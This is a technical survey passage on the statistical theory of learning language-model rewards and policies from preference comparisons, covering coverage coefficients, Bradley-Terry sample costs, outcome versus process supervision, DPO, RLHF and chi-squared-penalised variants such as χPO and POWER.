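Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards that are linear in known features, r(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀθ⋆. For a language model, φ is usually the output of the pretrained network without its last layer. The outcome of comparison i depends on θ⋆ only through z_iᵀθ⋆, where z_i is the feature vector of one response minus that of the other. The matrix that matters is the covariance of these differences,

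Σ_Δ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

A feature with the same value for both responses, such as prompt length, adds nothing to Σ_Δ, even if it is common in the data.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one response has features (1, 1) and the other has features (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1) or (0, −1), so Σ_Δ = diag(0, 1), and no number of comparisons determines θ₁. Mean-feature coverage for a policy that always gives the first response would be infinite. But choosing between the responses requires only θ₂, which the data cover perfectly. Subtracting a baseline vector v from the policy's average features removes the problem:

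C_Δ(π) = (E_π[φ] − v)ᵀ Σ_Δ⁻¹ (E_π[φ] − v).

With v = (1, 0), the remaining vector is (0, 1) and C_Δ = 1. Subtracting v changes the estimated return of every policy by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Another choice is the average features of a baseline policy, and C_Δ then measures how well the data cover the comparator relative to that baseline.

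Indirect comparisons also contribute to coverage, but less efficiently. Suppose each response has its own indicator feature, and annotators compare a with b and b with c, but never a with c. If each pair receives half of the comparisons, C_Δ for a relative to c is 4, whereas direct comparisons would give 1. A chain of k links with comparisons split equally among them gives k², so ten links require a hundred times as many comparisons as comparing the two responses directly. If no chain connects two responses, C_Δ is infinite.

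The usual estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood of the observed preferences. Write σ′_min for the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences that the model class allows. Apart from a small regularisation term, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ Σ_Δ (θ̂ − θ⋆) ≲ (d + log(1/δ)) / (σ′_min² n).

The proof obtains the bound by dividing the noise in the log-likelihood's gradient by the log-likelihood's curvature. The curvature is the average of z_i z_iᵀ, weighted by the sigmoid's slope at each comparison, so it is at least σ′_min Σ_Δ. At the true θ⋆, the gradient would be zero without noise. With n random outcomes, its length, after rescaling by Σ_Δ, is of order √(d/n). If feature vectors have length at most L and θ has length at most B, reward differences can reach 2LB. The proof uses this range, although the lemma states the constant with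 LB.

Zhu and colleagues prove that InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs also converges, with Σ_Δ averaged over all the pairs. In large samples, fitting the probability of the complete ranking gives an estimate with lower variance than splitting it into pairs. In their simulations, this advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for four.

### A likely reward model and a bad policy

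The error bound does not guarantee that the response with the highest estimated reward is a good one. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with four responses to a single prompt and θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃, which a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If a₂ wins, the likelihood increases with θ₁, and for large n the estimate of θ₁ becomes positive. The model then gives a₁ a higher reward than a₄ and a₂ a higher reward than a₃, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not help, because θ₁ cancels from the difference in their rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for n above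 500. It approaches 0.27 as n grows. The error bound still holds, because even an error of 2.4 in θ₁ adds only 2.4²/n to its left-hand side.

As with logged rewards, pessimism removes the need to cover the policy that the learner happens to choose. Pessimistic maximum likelihood keeps every θ that satisfies the error bound with θ in place of θ⋆, and evaluates each policy by its worst return over this set, relative to v. If w is the square root of the right-hand side of the bound, including its constant, the worst return is

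(E_π[φ] − v)ᵀθ̂ − w √C_Δ(π).

Picking the policy with the highest such value gives

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ √( C_Δ(π_cp) (d + log(1/δ)) / (σ′_min² n) ).

In the example, with v = (0, 0, 0), the features of a₃, the worst value for a₃ is 0. If the set contains θ⋆, the worst values for a₁ and a₂ cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the learner never picks them. The features of a₄ are (0, 1, 0), the difference between those of a₁ and a₂, and C_Δ for a₄ is about 1. The n − 1 comparisons that gave no information about θ₁ therefore determine precisely how much better a₄ is than a₃. With few comparisons the learner may choose a₃ and lose 0.1, but with enough it chooses a₄.

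Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(C_Δ d/n) for all algorithms, so the dependence on coverage, the number of features and n cannot be improved in the worst case. This bound holds the range of the rewards fixed, so it does not show how the loss must depend on σ′_min.

### The slope of the sigmoid

Even when Σ_Δ is well conditioned, the comparisons may contain little information. The slope σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the rate at which the preference probability responds to a change in the reward difference z. At large differences annotators almost always agree, so the probability barely changes. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons of a single pair needed to estimate its reward difference with a standard error of 0.1, according to large-sample theory:

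| Reward difference | Preference probability | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

A learner seldom needs to know whether a reward difference is 10 or 11, since the same response is better either way. That precision matters more when the data compare good responses only with bad ones. Suppose two responses are 10 and 10.5 reward units better than a third, and annotators compare each of them only with the third, so both win nearly every time. Estimating the gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 then takes about 930,000 comparisons of each with the third, but only about 70 direct comparisons between the two. Σ_Δ does not reflect this difference in sample size, because it weights all comparisons equally.

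Published bounds depend even more strongly on the slope. As the reward difference rises from 0 to 10, the last column of the table grows 5,500-fold, but the number of comparisons required by the bound of Zhu and colleagues grows 30-million-fold. This number grows faster because the proof treats every outcome as equally noisy, although the variance of an outcome equals the slope, so the noise falls along with the information. The bound also applies the smallest slope in the range to every comparison, even if most pairs have similar rewards.

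For returns between 0 and V_max, the error bound in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) contains a factor of V_max e^{2V_max}. The paper calls the exponential dependence on V_max a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model. The example with two good responses supports this claim for comparisons with large gaps, but for comparisons between near-equal responses the exponential factor is a worst-case allowance.

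In tasks with many steps, comparing single actions can reduce this factor. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that annotators compare two actions in the same state and judge them by Q⋆. The slope then depends on the range of the advantage, which is the difference between an action's Q⋆ value and that of the best action. If a process has 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 50, and the slope at that difference is about 2 × 10⁻²². If a single action followed by optimal play never lowers the total reward by more than 2, the smallest slope is about 0.1.

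This method fits the advantages by maximum likelihood and acts greedily. Its data must cover the states the optimal policy visits. Of the two actions compared, one must come from a distribution that covers the optimal policy's choices and the other from a distribution that covers all actions. The method also needs a margin between the best action and the others, similar to the value gap Chen and Jiang use. With a strict gap, the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/ε. The demanding assumption is that annotators judge each action by what would follow if all later decisions were optimal.

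### Comparisons of whole trajectories

More often, annotators compare complete trajectories. Zhan and colleagues draw the two trajectories of each pair from distributions μ₀ and μ₁, and let the reward be any function of the whole trajectory. This suits text, where a quality score usually applies to the full response. For a candidate reward function r, let

e_r(τ, τ′) = [ r⋆(τ) − r⋆(τ′) ] − [ r(τ) − r(τ′) ]

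be its error on the difference between two trajectories. Their coverage coefficient, in squared form, is the largest value over r of

(E[e_r(τ, τ′)])² / E_data[e_r(τ, τ′)²],

where τ in the numerator comes from the comparator and τ′ from a baseline distribution. Only functions that underestimate the comparator's advantage over the baseline count, because the algorithm is pessimistic. It keeps all the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return relative to the baseline. The number of comparisons needed grows as the squared coefficient divided by ε², with a further factor of 1/σ′_min².

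If the comparator is itself the baseline, the coefficient is zero. The learned policy is therefore, with high probability, at least as good as the baseline, so Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₀ or μ₁ for that role. For linear rewards, the squared coefficient never exceeds C_Δ. If the class contains every function of the trajectory and the baseline is μ₁, it can be as large as the per-trajectory ratio

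C_tr = max over τ of d^{π_cp}(τ) / μ₀(τ).

This per-trajectory ratio is like the importance weight of a whole trajectory, and it can equal C^H even when the largest state-action ratio at each step is only C. The learner needs the per-trajectory ratio only to estimate rewards. If the transition rule is unknown, the learner can estimate it step by step, and coverage of the comparator at each step is enough for that.

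Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough for the rewards, even if the total is a sum of rewards for the individual steps. For any C > 1 and any horizon of at least 2, some problem has per-step ratios of at most C but an expected loss that stays above a constant of order min{C − 1, 1}, no matter how many comparisons the learner has.

### When totals reveal the rewards of single steps

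Jia and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion two years later. In their setting, each trajectory carries only its total reward, which is known as outcome supervision, as opposed to process supervision, where every step has its own label. The learner fits a function r̂ for single steps by least squares, so that its sum along each trajectory matches the total. It then fills in the missing rewards and runs any ordinary offline algorithm. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and G is the class of candidate reward functions, every policy satisfies

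|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^{3/2} √( C log(|G|/δ) / n ),

where C is the largest per-step ratio of π to the data. The same holds for preferences between trajectories, with the additional factor V_max e^{2V_max}.

A two-step example shows how both results can be true. There is one state per step and two actions, 0 and 1. In problem A, action 0 earns 1/2 at each step and action 1 earns nothing. In problem B, the rewards are swapped. Suppose half of the logged trajectories are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so no per-step ratio exceeds 2. But every logged trajectory earns 1/2 in total in both problems, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. The best policy earns 1 by repeating the right action, and any learner loses at least 1/2 in one of the two problems.

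No single Markov policy could have produced these data. A policy that chooses both actions at random would also produce (0, 0) and (1, 1), and comparing those two would soon separate A from B. Jia and colleagues assume that all trajectories come from one Markov policy, while Zhan and colleagues allow arbitrary distributions over trajectories. Jia and colleagues' assumption can easily fail in practice. The data in the example could come from a person who remembers the first action and tries the other, or from pooled logs of two policies, one that always plays (0, 1) and one that always plays (1, 0).

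The proof of Jia and colleagues uses the Markov property in the same way. Let f = r⋆ − r̂ be the error of the fitted rewards. A small total error along a trajectory could hide a large positive error in the early steps and a large negative one later. Under a Markov policy, however, what happens before and after a given state is independent once we know the state. The variance of the total error among trajectories through that state is therefore the variance of the earlier part plus the variance of the later part. If the total error is small in the data, both parts must be nearly constant at every state that the data visit often, and the two constants cancel. States where this fails are rare in the data, and a policy with per-step ratios of at most C visits them at most C times as often. The result is that

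E_π[ f(τ)² ] ≲ H³ C E_data[ f(τ)² ],

up to logarithmic factors. In the two-step problem, f would be 1 on (0, 0) and 0 on every logged trajectory if the true problem were A and the learner settled on B, so no inequality of this kind could hold.

Zhan and colleagues also measure coverage against μ₀ alone, but that difference matters less. If μ₀ comes from one Markov policy and the two trajectories are independent, predicting all the comparisons well forces f to be nearly constant over μ₀. The argument then holds, and the constant cancels when the learner compares two policies.

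Because r̂ is fixed before the learner chooses a policy, the basic method requires all-policy coverage. Jia and colleagues reduce this to single-policy coverage by fitting a separate pessimistic reward function for each policy. Ren and Xie combine the fitted rewards with the pessimistic mirror descent of Xie and colleagues. They also need the data to cover only the comparator policy, but they assume Bellman completeness for every candidate reward function, since the learner does not know which one is correct. When returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and H, the bound of Jia and colleagues corresponds to H⁵C/ε² trajectories and that of Ren and Xie to H⁴C/ε².

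| Result | Reward | Source of trajectories | Coverage | Trajectories or comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, upper bound | Any function of the trajectory | Any two distributions | Comparator, per trajectory or less | 1/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues, lower bound | Sum over steps | Any two distributions | Optimal policy, per step | Impossible |
| Jia and colleagues | Sum over steps | One Markov policy | All policies, per step; comparator with pessimism | 1/ε² |
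| Ren and Xie, sum | Sum over steps | One Markov policy | Comparator, per step | 1/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Product over steps | One Markov policy | Optimal policy, per step | 2^H |

In the last row, a single failure makes the total zero, so almost every logged trajectory has the same label and the variance argument doesn't apply.

These positive results change little for language models. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is the text so far, state-action coverage essentially reduces to per-trajectory coverage. The results can help in tasks such as robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same state.

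The horizon also affects the comparison model. Ren and Xie's bound for preferences is still of order H²√(C/n), multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model over returns from 0 to H. They treat these constants as fixed. In their version of Bradley-Terry, however, a parameter multiplies the difference in returns, and unless it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/H, the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve falls exponentially with the horizon. The bound then keeps an exponential factor from the comparison model, even after good per-step coverage removes the other one.

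### What step-by-step labels are worth

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, apart from polynomial factors in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had found such a gap in experiments that used a large reward model to label mathematical solutions, either step by step or as a whole. Smaller reward models were trained on these labels and then used to pick the best of 500 attempts at a problem. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They also beat labels that only checked the final answer, which accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

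A polynomial factor is large enough to explain such a gap without any fault in the algorithms. At 20 steps, H³ is 8,000. Part of this factor is unavoidable, since Ren and Xie's lower bound for outcome labels is H times the known bound of H³/ε² for step labels. Their hard problem is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so neither exploration nor coverage explains the difficulty. An outcome label in this setting has to be right only on average and may vary by as much as H, so detecting that one action is better by Δ takes on the order of H²/Δ² trajectories. Choosing the worse action at every step lowers the return by HΔ, and setting HΔ = ε gives H⁴/ε².

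*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio of order H/ln H between the two kinds of supervision for training verifiers of H-step reasoning chains. Its hard case is a set of chain generators that have the same overall success rate and differ only in which step has a raised error rate. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which rules out an exponential difference but allows a factor of this size.

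### Numerical ratings as pairs

Even when the data contain numerical scores, developers sometimes turn them into pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when this helps. They compare a pointwise method, which regresses the scores on the features, with a pairwise one, which regresses score differences between responses to the same prompt. Both use squared loss instead of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the sigmoid's slope plays no role. The main difference is that the pointwise method depends on the covariance of the features, while the pairwise method depends on the covariance of feature differences.

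One of their examples has a single prompt and two responses. The common response has feature 1, and the rare one, which makes up a fraction p of the data, has feature 2. The reward is θ times the feature, so θ is also the reward gap between the responses. The pointwise method learns θ from every score, and its estimate has variance σ²/((1 + 3p)N), where σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of scores. The pairwise method learns θ only from pairs that contain both responses, and its estimate has variance σ²/(p(1 − p)N). At p = 0.01, the pairwise method needs about 104 times as much data as the pointwise method to reach the same variance.

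The pairwise method can do better than the pointwise method if the scores contain an offset that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the scorer adds 1 to both responses. The pairwise estimate does not change, but the pointwise estimate of θ rises by (1 + p)/(1 + 3p), or 0.98, however large N is. If θ were −0.5, the pointwise method would choose the wrong response. The pairwise method can also do better when one feature describes only the prompt and is rarely nonzero, because the pointwise method has to estimate that feature's weight from few observations, while the pairwise method does not use it.

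Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 200 contexts and eight actions per context. Without an offset, the pointwise method had the lower loss at every positive rate of informative comparisons they tried. When 2% of the actions had the less common sign on the feature that determined the reward, the pairwise method had the lower loss once the offset was large enough.

They also trained linear reward models on 800 prompts, using responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise method chose significantly better responses on 200 held-out prompts for all three. At 512 responses per prompt, its loss was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

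## Direct preference optimisation and the limits of the KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner needs a confidence set for the reward function, and this set is hard to compute for a large language model. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds the penalty into a loss that needs no separate reward model.

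The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), for which it is the best policy. Z(x) cancels from the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model. If the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the DPO loss is

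−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Training minimises the average of this loss over the logged comparisons, without sampling any responses from the model.

The DPO loss depends on π only through the ratio of π(y⁺ | x) to π(y⁻ | x). Suppose π_ref gives two responses about 50% each, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. With unlimited comparisons of the two, a policy that gives them 73% and 27% minimises the loss. A policy that gives them 7.3% and 2.7%, and puts the other 90% on a response that never appears in the data, has the same loss. If π_ref gives that third response a probability of one in a million, the second policy has a KL divergence from π_ref of about 12, compared with 0.1 for the first. The original objective would penalise the second policy heavily, but the DPO loss does not, because the third response's probability does not appear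 in it.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a reward model r̂ to the same comparisons that DPO uses, then maximises the KL-penalised reward, J_β(π), using responses sampled from the current policy. This second stage is "online" only in that it uses fresh samples, and it collects no new human judgements.

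Global coverage, which is all-policy coverage for a one-step problem, requires π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. KL-ball coverage requires the same ratio to be at most C_kl, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most a radius ε_kl.

Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, of which π_ref produces only the first two. They assume that DPO learns the rewards of y₁ and y₂ with a mean squared error of at most ε. A policy can meet this condition with implicit rewards that are √ε too low for both responses. Its probabilities for y₁ and y₂ are then exp(−√ε/β) times the optimal ones, and the remaining probability goes to y₃. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, y₃ receives 9.5%. Since π_ref never produces y₃, the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, and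 J_β, computed with the true reward, is −∞.

The infinite loss comes entirely from the penalty, because the true rewards are bounded and 9.5% of responses can lower the average reward by only a limited amount. The construction also proves only that a bad policy is compatible with a small error, not that training would find this policy. However, the assumption favours DPO, because real comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and y₃ could then receive 90% as easily as 9.5%.

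The positive results use the fact that each method's policy is optimal for its own estimated reward. The penalties then cancel, and the suboptimality is at most

E_{π⋆}[ r⋆ − r̂ ] + E_{π̂}[ r̂ − r⋆ ],

where r⋆ is the true reward and π⋆ maximises the true J_β. Moving both averages to π_ref gives a bound of order C_glo√ε for DPO and C_kl√ε for RLHF. The proof pays the full constant because it moves a pair of responses at once. Treating them separately would give the square root.

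RLHF gets the weaker condition because its policy stays inside a KL ball. If r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′, the learned policy must do at least as well under r̂ as π_ref, whose penalty is zero. Hence β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) is at most the gain in estimated reward, and

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

This separation depends on the bound R′. If the reward model could give y₃ an arbitrarily high reward, RLHF would fail on the same example. Practitioners clip or normalise the outputs of reward models, but they have no equally natural way to bound a policy's implicit reward on responses it has not been trained on. The result also assumes that the logged responses come from π_ref and that RLHF enforces the KL penalty using fresh samples. DPO would have the same guarantee if it discarded every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β. The paper's HyPO algorithm approximates this constraint by adding a KL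 penalty on fresh samples.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, because the result can depend on how often each pair is compared. For example, let three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 2, let π_ref be uniform, and let the policy class contain only policies proportional to 1, e^θ and e^{2θ}, so no density ratio exceeds 3. If 90% of comparisons are between the first two responses and 10% between the last two, the best fit has a negative θ, and the policy ranks the best response last. With equal numbers of comparisons, θ is positive and the best response comes first. The example is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes a small reward error ε that no policy in this class can reach, but it shows that this assumption can fail when the policy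 class is restricted.

### What a small KL divergence allows

The KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so a large ratio on an unlikely response adds little to it. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within ε_kl of π_ref can have a ratio as large as

exp( ε_kl / π(y | x) ).

Suppose the new policy gives a response a probability of 0.1 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1. The ratio of the new policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's can be near e¹⁰, or about 22,000, because the response contributes only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the divergence.

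KL-ball coverage can therefore be almost as demanding as global coverage. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem uses a ball of radius 20. If the rarest response to a prompt has probability one in a million under π_ref, C_glo is a million for an unrestricted policy class. A policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from π_ref, so it lies inside the ball and C_kl is also a million. Long texts often have probabilities below e^(−200), but some policy in the ball can still give such a response about 10% probability, which makes C_kl only ten times smaller than C_glo. The two conditions differ greatly when π_ref rules out some responses completely, as in the three-response example, or when the policy class excludes the worst policies in the ball.

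Bounded rewards limit the probability ratio between the policy that RLHF returns and the reference policy to exp(2R′/β). This is smaller than the ratio for the worst policy in the KL ball, but at these values it can still reach 485 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the optimal policy alone is not enough for RLHF, because the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism.

### A chi-squared penalty

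Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the penalty with one that measures how far reward errors can grow. Let e = r̂ − r⋆ be the error of the reward model, shifted for each prompt so that its average under π_ref is zero, and let ε_r be its root mean square under π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[e] = E_{π_ref}[ (π/π_ref) e ] ≤ √(C^π) ε_r, with C^π = E_{π_ref}[ (π/π_ref)² ] = E_π[ π/π_ref ].

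This C^π is the average squared ratio from the single-policy analysis, and it equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence in the convention of Huang and colleagues. Since e averages to zero, subtracting 1 from the ratio reduces the factor to √(C^π − 1). An error proportional to π/π_ref − 1 attains this value, so the chi-squared divergence determines exactly how much a reward error can grow in the worst case.

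In the example with a probability of 0.1 and a ratio of 22,000, C^π is about 2,200 although the KL divergence is about 1. Suppose the reward model overestimates that one response by 1 and is correct everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error under π_ref is 0.002, but it overestimates the policy's return by 0.1, which is 47 times that error.

Now suppose that the learner maximises E_π[r̂] − βC^π. For the learned policy, the penalty offsets the possible overestimate, because

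√(C^π̂) ε_r − βC^π̂ ≤ ε_r²/(4β),

however large C^π̂ is. For any comparator policy it follows that

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^{π_cp}) ε_r + βC^{π_cp} + ε_r²/(4β),

where J is the expected true reward without a penalty. The coverage of the learned policy has dropped out, as in the bandit argument for lower confidence bounds. A large β makes the learner too cautious and a small one lets it exploit errors in r̂. Setting β = ε_r/√(C^{π_cp}) balances the two and gives a bound of order √(C^{π_cp}) ε_r.

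To avoid training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues derive a loss in the same way as DPO. The chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, where the formula for the implicit reward breaks down, so they add the KL penalty back to keep every probability positive. The implicit reward becomes

β( π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ).

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) uses this expression in the DPO loss and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under the combined penalty has a density ratio of at most about 1 + R_max/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these bounds are about 11 and 22,000.

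For a suitable β, the guarantee is

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^{2R_max} √( C^{π_cp} log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The policy class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and the responses must come from π_ref. The right β depends on the comparator's coverage, which the learner may not know. Making β proportional to 1/√n works for all comparators at once but replaces √(C^{π_cp}) with C^{π_cp}. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for separate reward models.

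Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from DPO with four responses:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward, function 1 (true) | Reward, function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

About 14% of datasets with n comparisons contain neither a₁ nor a₂, so both reward functions fit equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one. The learner can still do well by choosing a₀, which makes up half the data. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, however, DPO gives the worthless a₂ a probability of 99.99%, while χPO gives it 0.8%.

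A larger β would help DPO here, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a₀ is only slightly better than the other responses. A large β keeps the policy too close to π_ref to benefit from this difference. Whatever β is, the loss relative to a₀ is at least of order 1/log n with constant probability. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves this bound, whereas the bound for χPO halves with four times as much data. In this example, DPO returns the same policy as fitting a reward model and maximising the KL-penalised reward exactly. RLHF therefore fails here too, which supports the conjecture of Song and colleagues, at least for returns measured without the KL penalty.

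In a summarisation experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally after one pass through the data at β = 0.05, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% respectively. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate fell to 0.5% after four passes, while χPO's stayed at 51.6%. The theory predicts this pattern, since a weak KL penalty barely limits the density ratio.

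The single-policy guarantee does not extend to general preferences, where annotators may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The problem then becomes a game, whose solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover a solution with a density ratio of at most 2, but every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of them. The learner also needs data on the responses that might beat its own. An iterative version of χPO succeeds if, for every policy, the data cover some policy that is nearly the best against it.

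### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Researchers have observed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a comparison, including the preferred one. Song and colleagues show that this can be the right behaviour when responses share features. In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only the first two. The printed reward weights, (10, 1), would make the first response the best, but the example works if they are swapped to (1, 10), which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, so comparisons of the first two also determine how much better the third is. Starting from a uniform π_ref with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the third response a probability of 98.9% and lowers that of the preferred second response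 from 33% to 1.1%.

The same behaviour appeared in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average probability of preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When the responses shared no features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, although the data contained no information about their rewards.

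Huang and colleagues give a four-response example of the harmful case. If a₁ and a₂ are missing from the data, DPO lowers the probability of every response that appears, because it has extrapolated from the wrong reward function. In the same situation, χPO raises the probability of a₀ from 50% to about 99%. A falling likelihood alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is generalising well or exploiting an error.

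### When the data come from another model

Developers often train on comparisons that someone else collected with a different model. π_ref then no longer describes the data, so a small divergence from it does not imply good coverage. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that several methods fail in this setting. In their three-response problem, the best response makes up more than half of the data, while a bad response appears in a single comparison and may win it by chance. For any number of comparisons from two upwards, DPO, two of its variants, and χPO with β at most 1/3 each lose more than 0.15 with a probability of at least 10%. The χPO result is compatible with the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, which requires data from π_ref.

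Rashidinejad and Tian also criticise the earlier counterexamples. The one from Huang and colleagues depends on the learner choosing a reward function that favours a response it has never seen. If each response had its own parameters, gradient training would not ordinarily change those of an unseen response. Rashidinejad and Tian's example avoids this objection because the bad response appears in the data. It also limits both the policy's parameters and the KL divergence between π_ref and the best policy.

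Their remedy, called POWER, chooses the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function among those that fit the comparisons well. In place of the KL penalty, it rewards a weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −E_x[ Σ_y w(y) π(y | x) log π(y | x) ],

which does not involve π_ref. The suboptimality falls as 1/√n, with a factor that depends on how well the data cover the comparator relative to a baseline, much like the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues. If w(y) is one over the length of the response, the entropy term adds only the logarithm of the vocabulary size times the maximum length.

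The practical version is a single loss that combines length-normalised log probabilities with a term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses. It solves the original robust problem only under regularity conditions on the reward class. The guarantee for a similar method, which adds a likelihood term to DPO, also depends on a condition that neural networks do not meet, namely that the class of rewards or policies is convex. This method fails on Huang and colleagues' example because the likelihood term is the same for both reward functions.

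POWER solves the three-response problem but not the opposite one, in which a good response that π_ref already favours loses its only comparison by chance. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian gradually adjust the preference labels during training, so that rarely compared pairs stop affecting the model while frequently compared pairs continue to.

Their experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama models fit the argument about data sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

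| Source of comparisons | Prompts | DPO | χPO | POWER with adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Helpsteer2 | 18.5% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| Existing dataset | UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| Sampled from the initial model | Helpsteer2 | 40.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Sampled from the initial model | UltraFeedback | 44.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

χPO did worse than DPO on existing datasets and about equally well on data from the initial model, as its assumptions would suggest. The initial models also differed between the two kinds of experiment, however, so the source of the data may not be the only reason.

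### Refinements since 2025

Several later methods are also designed to give single-policy guarantees without explicit confidence sets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically. The learner does not need to know which policy produced the responses, but the proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses numerical ratings as well as preferences, and its guarantee draws on the chi-squared analysis.

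The degree of pessimism also matters. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which calibrates sets of plausible outcomes on held-out data, to choose which possibilities the learner should guard against. In synthetic tests with known rewards, guarding against every possibility gave a larger loss than the calibrated method at every dataset size. The calibrated method's loss fell as the training data grew, but levelled off above zero while the calibration data stayed fixed.

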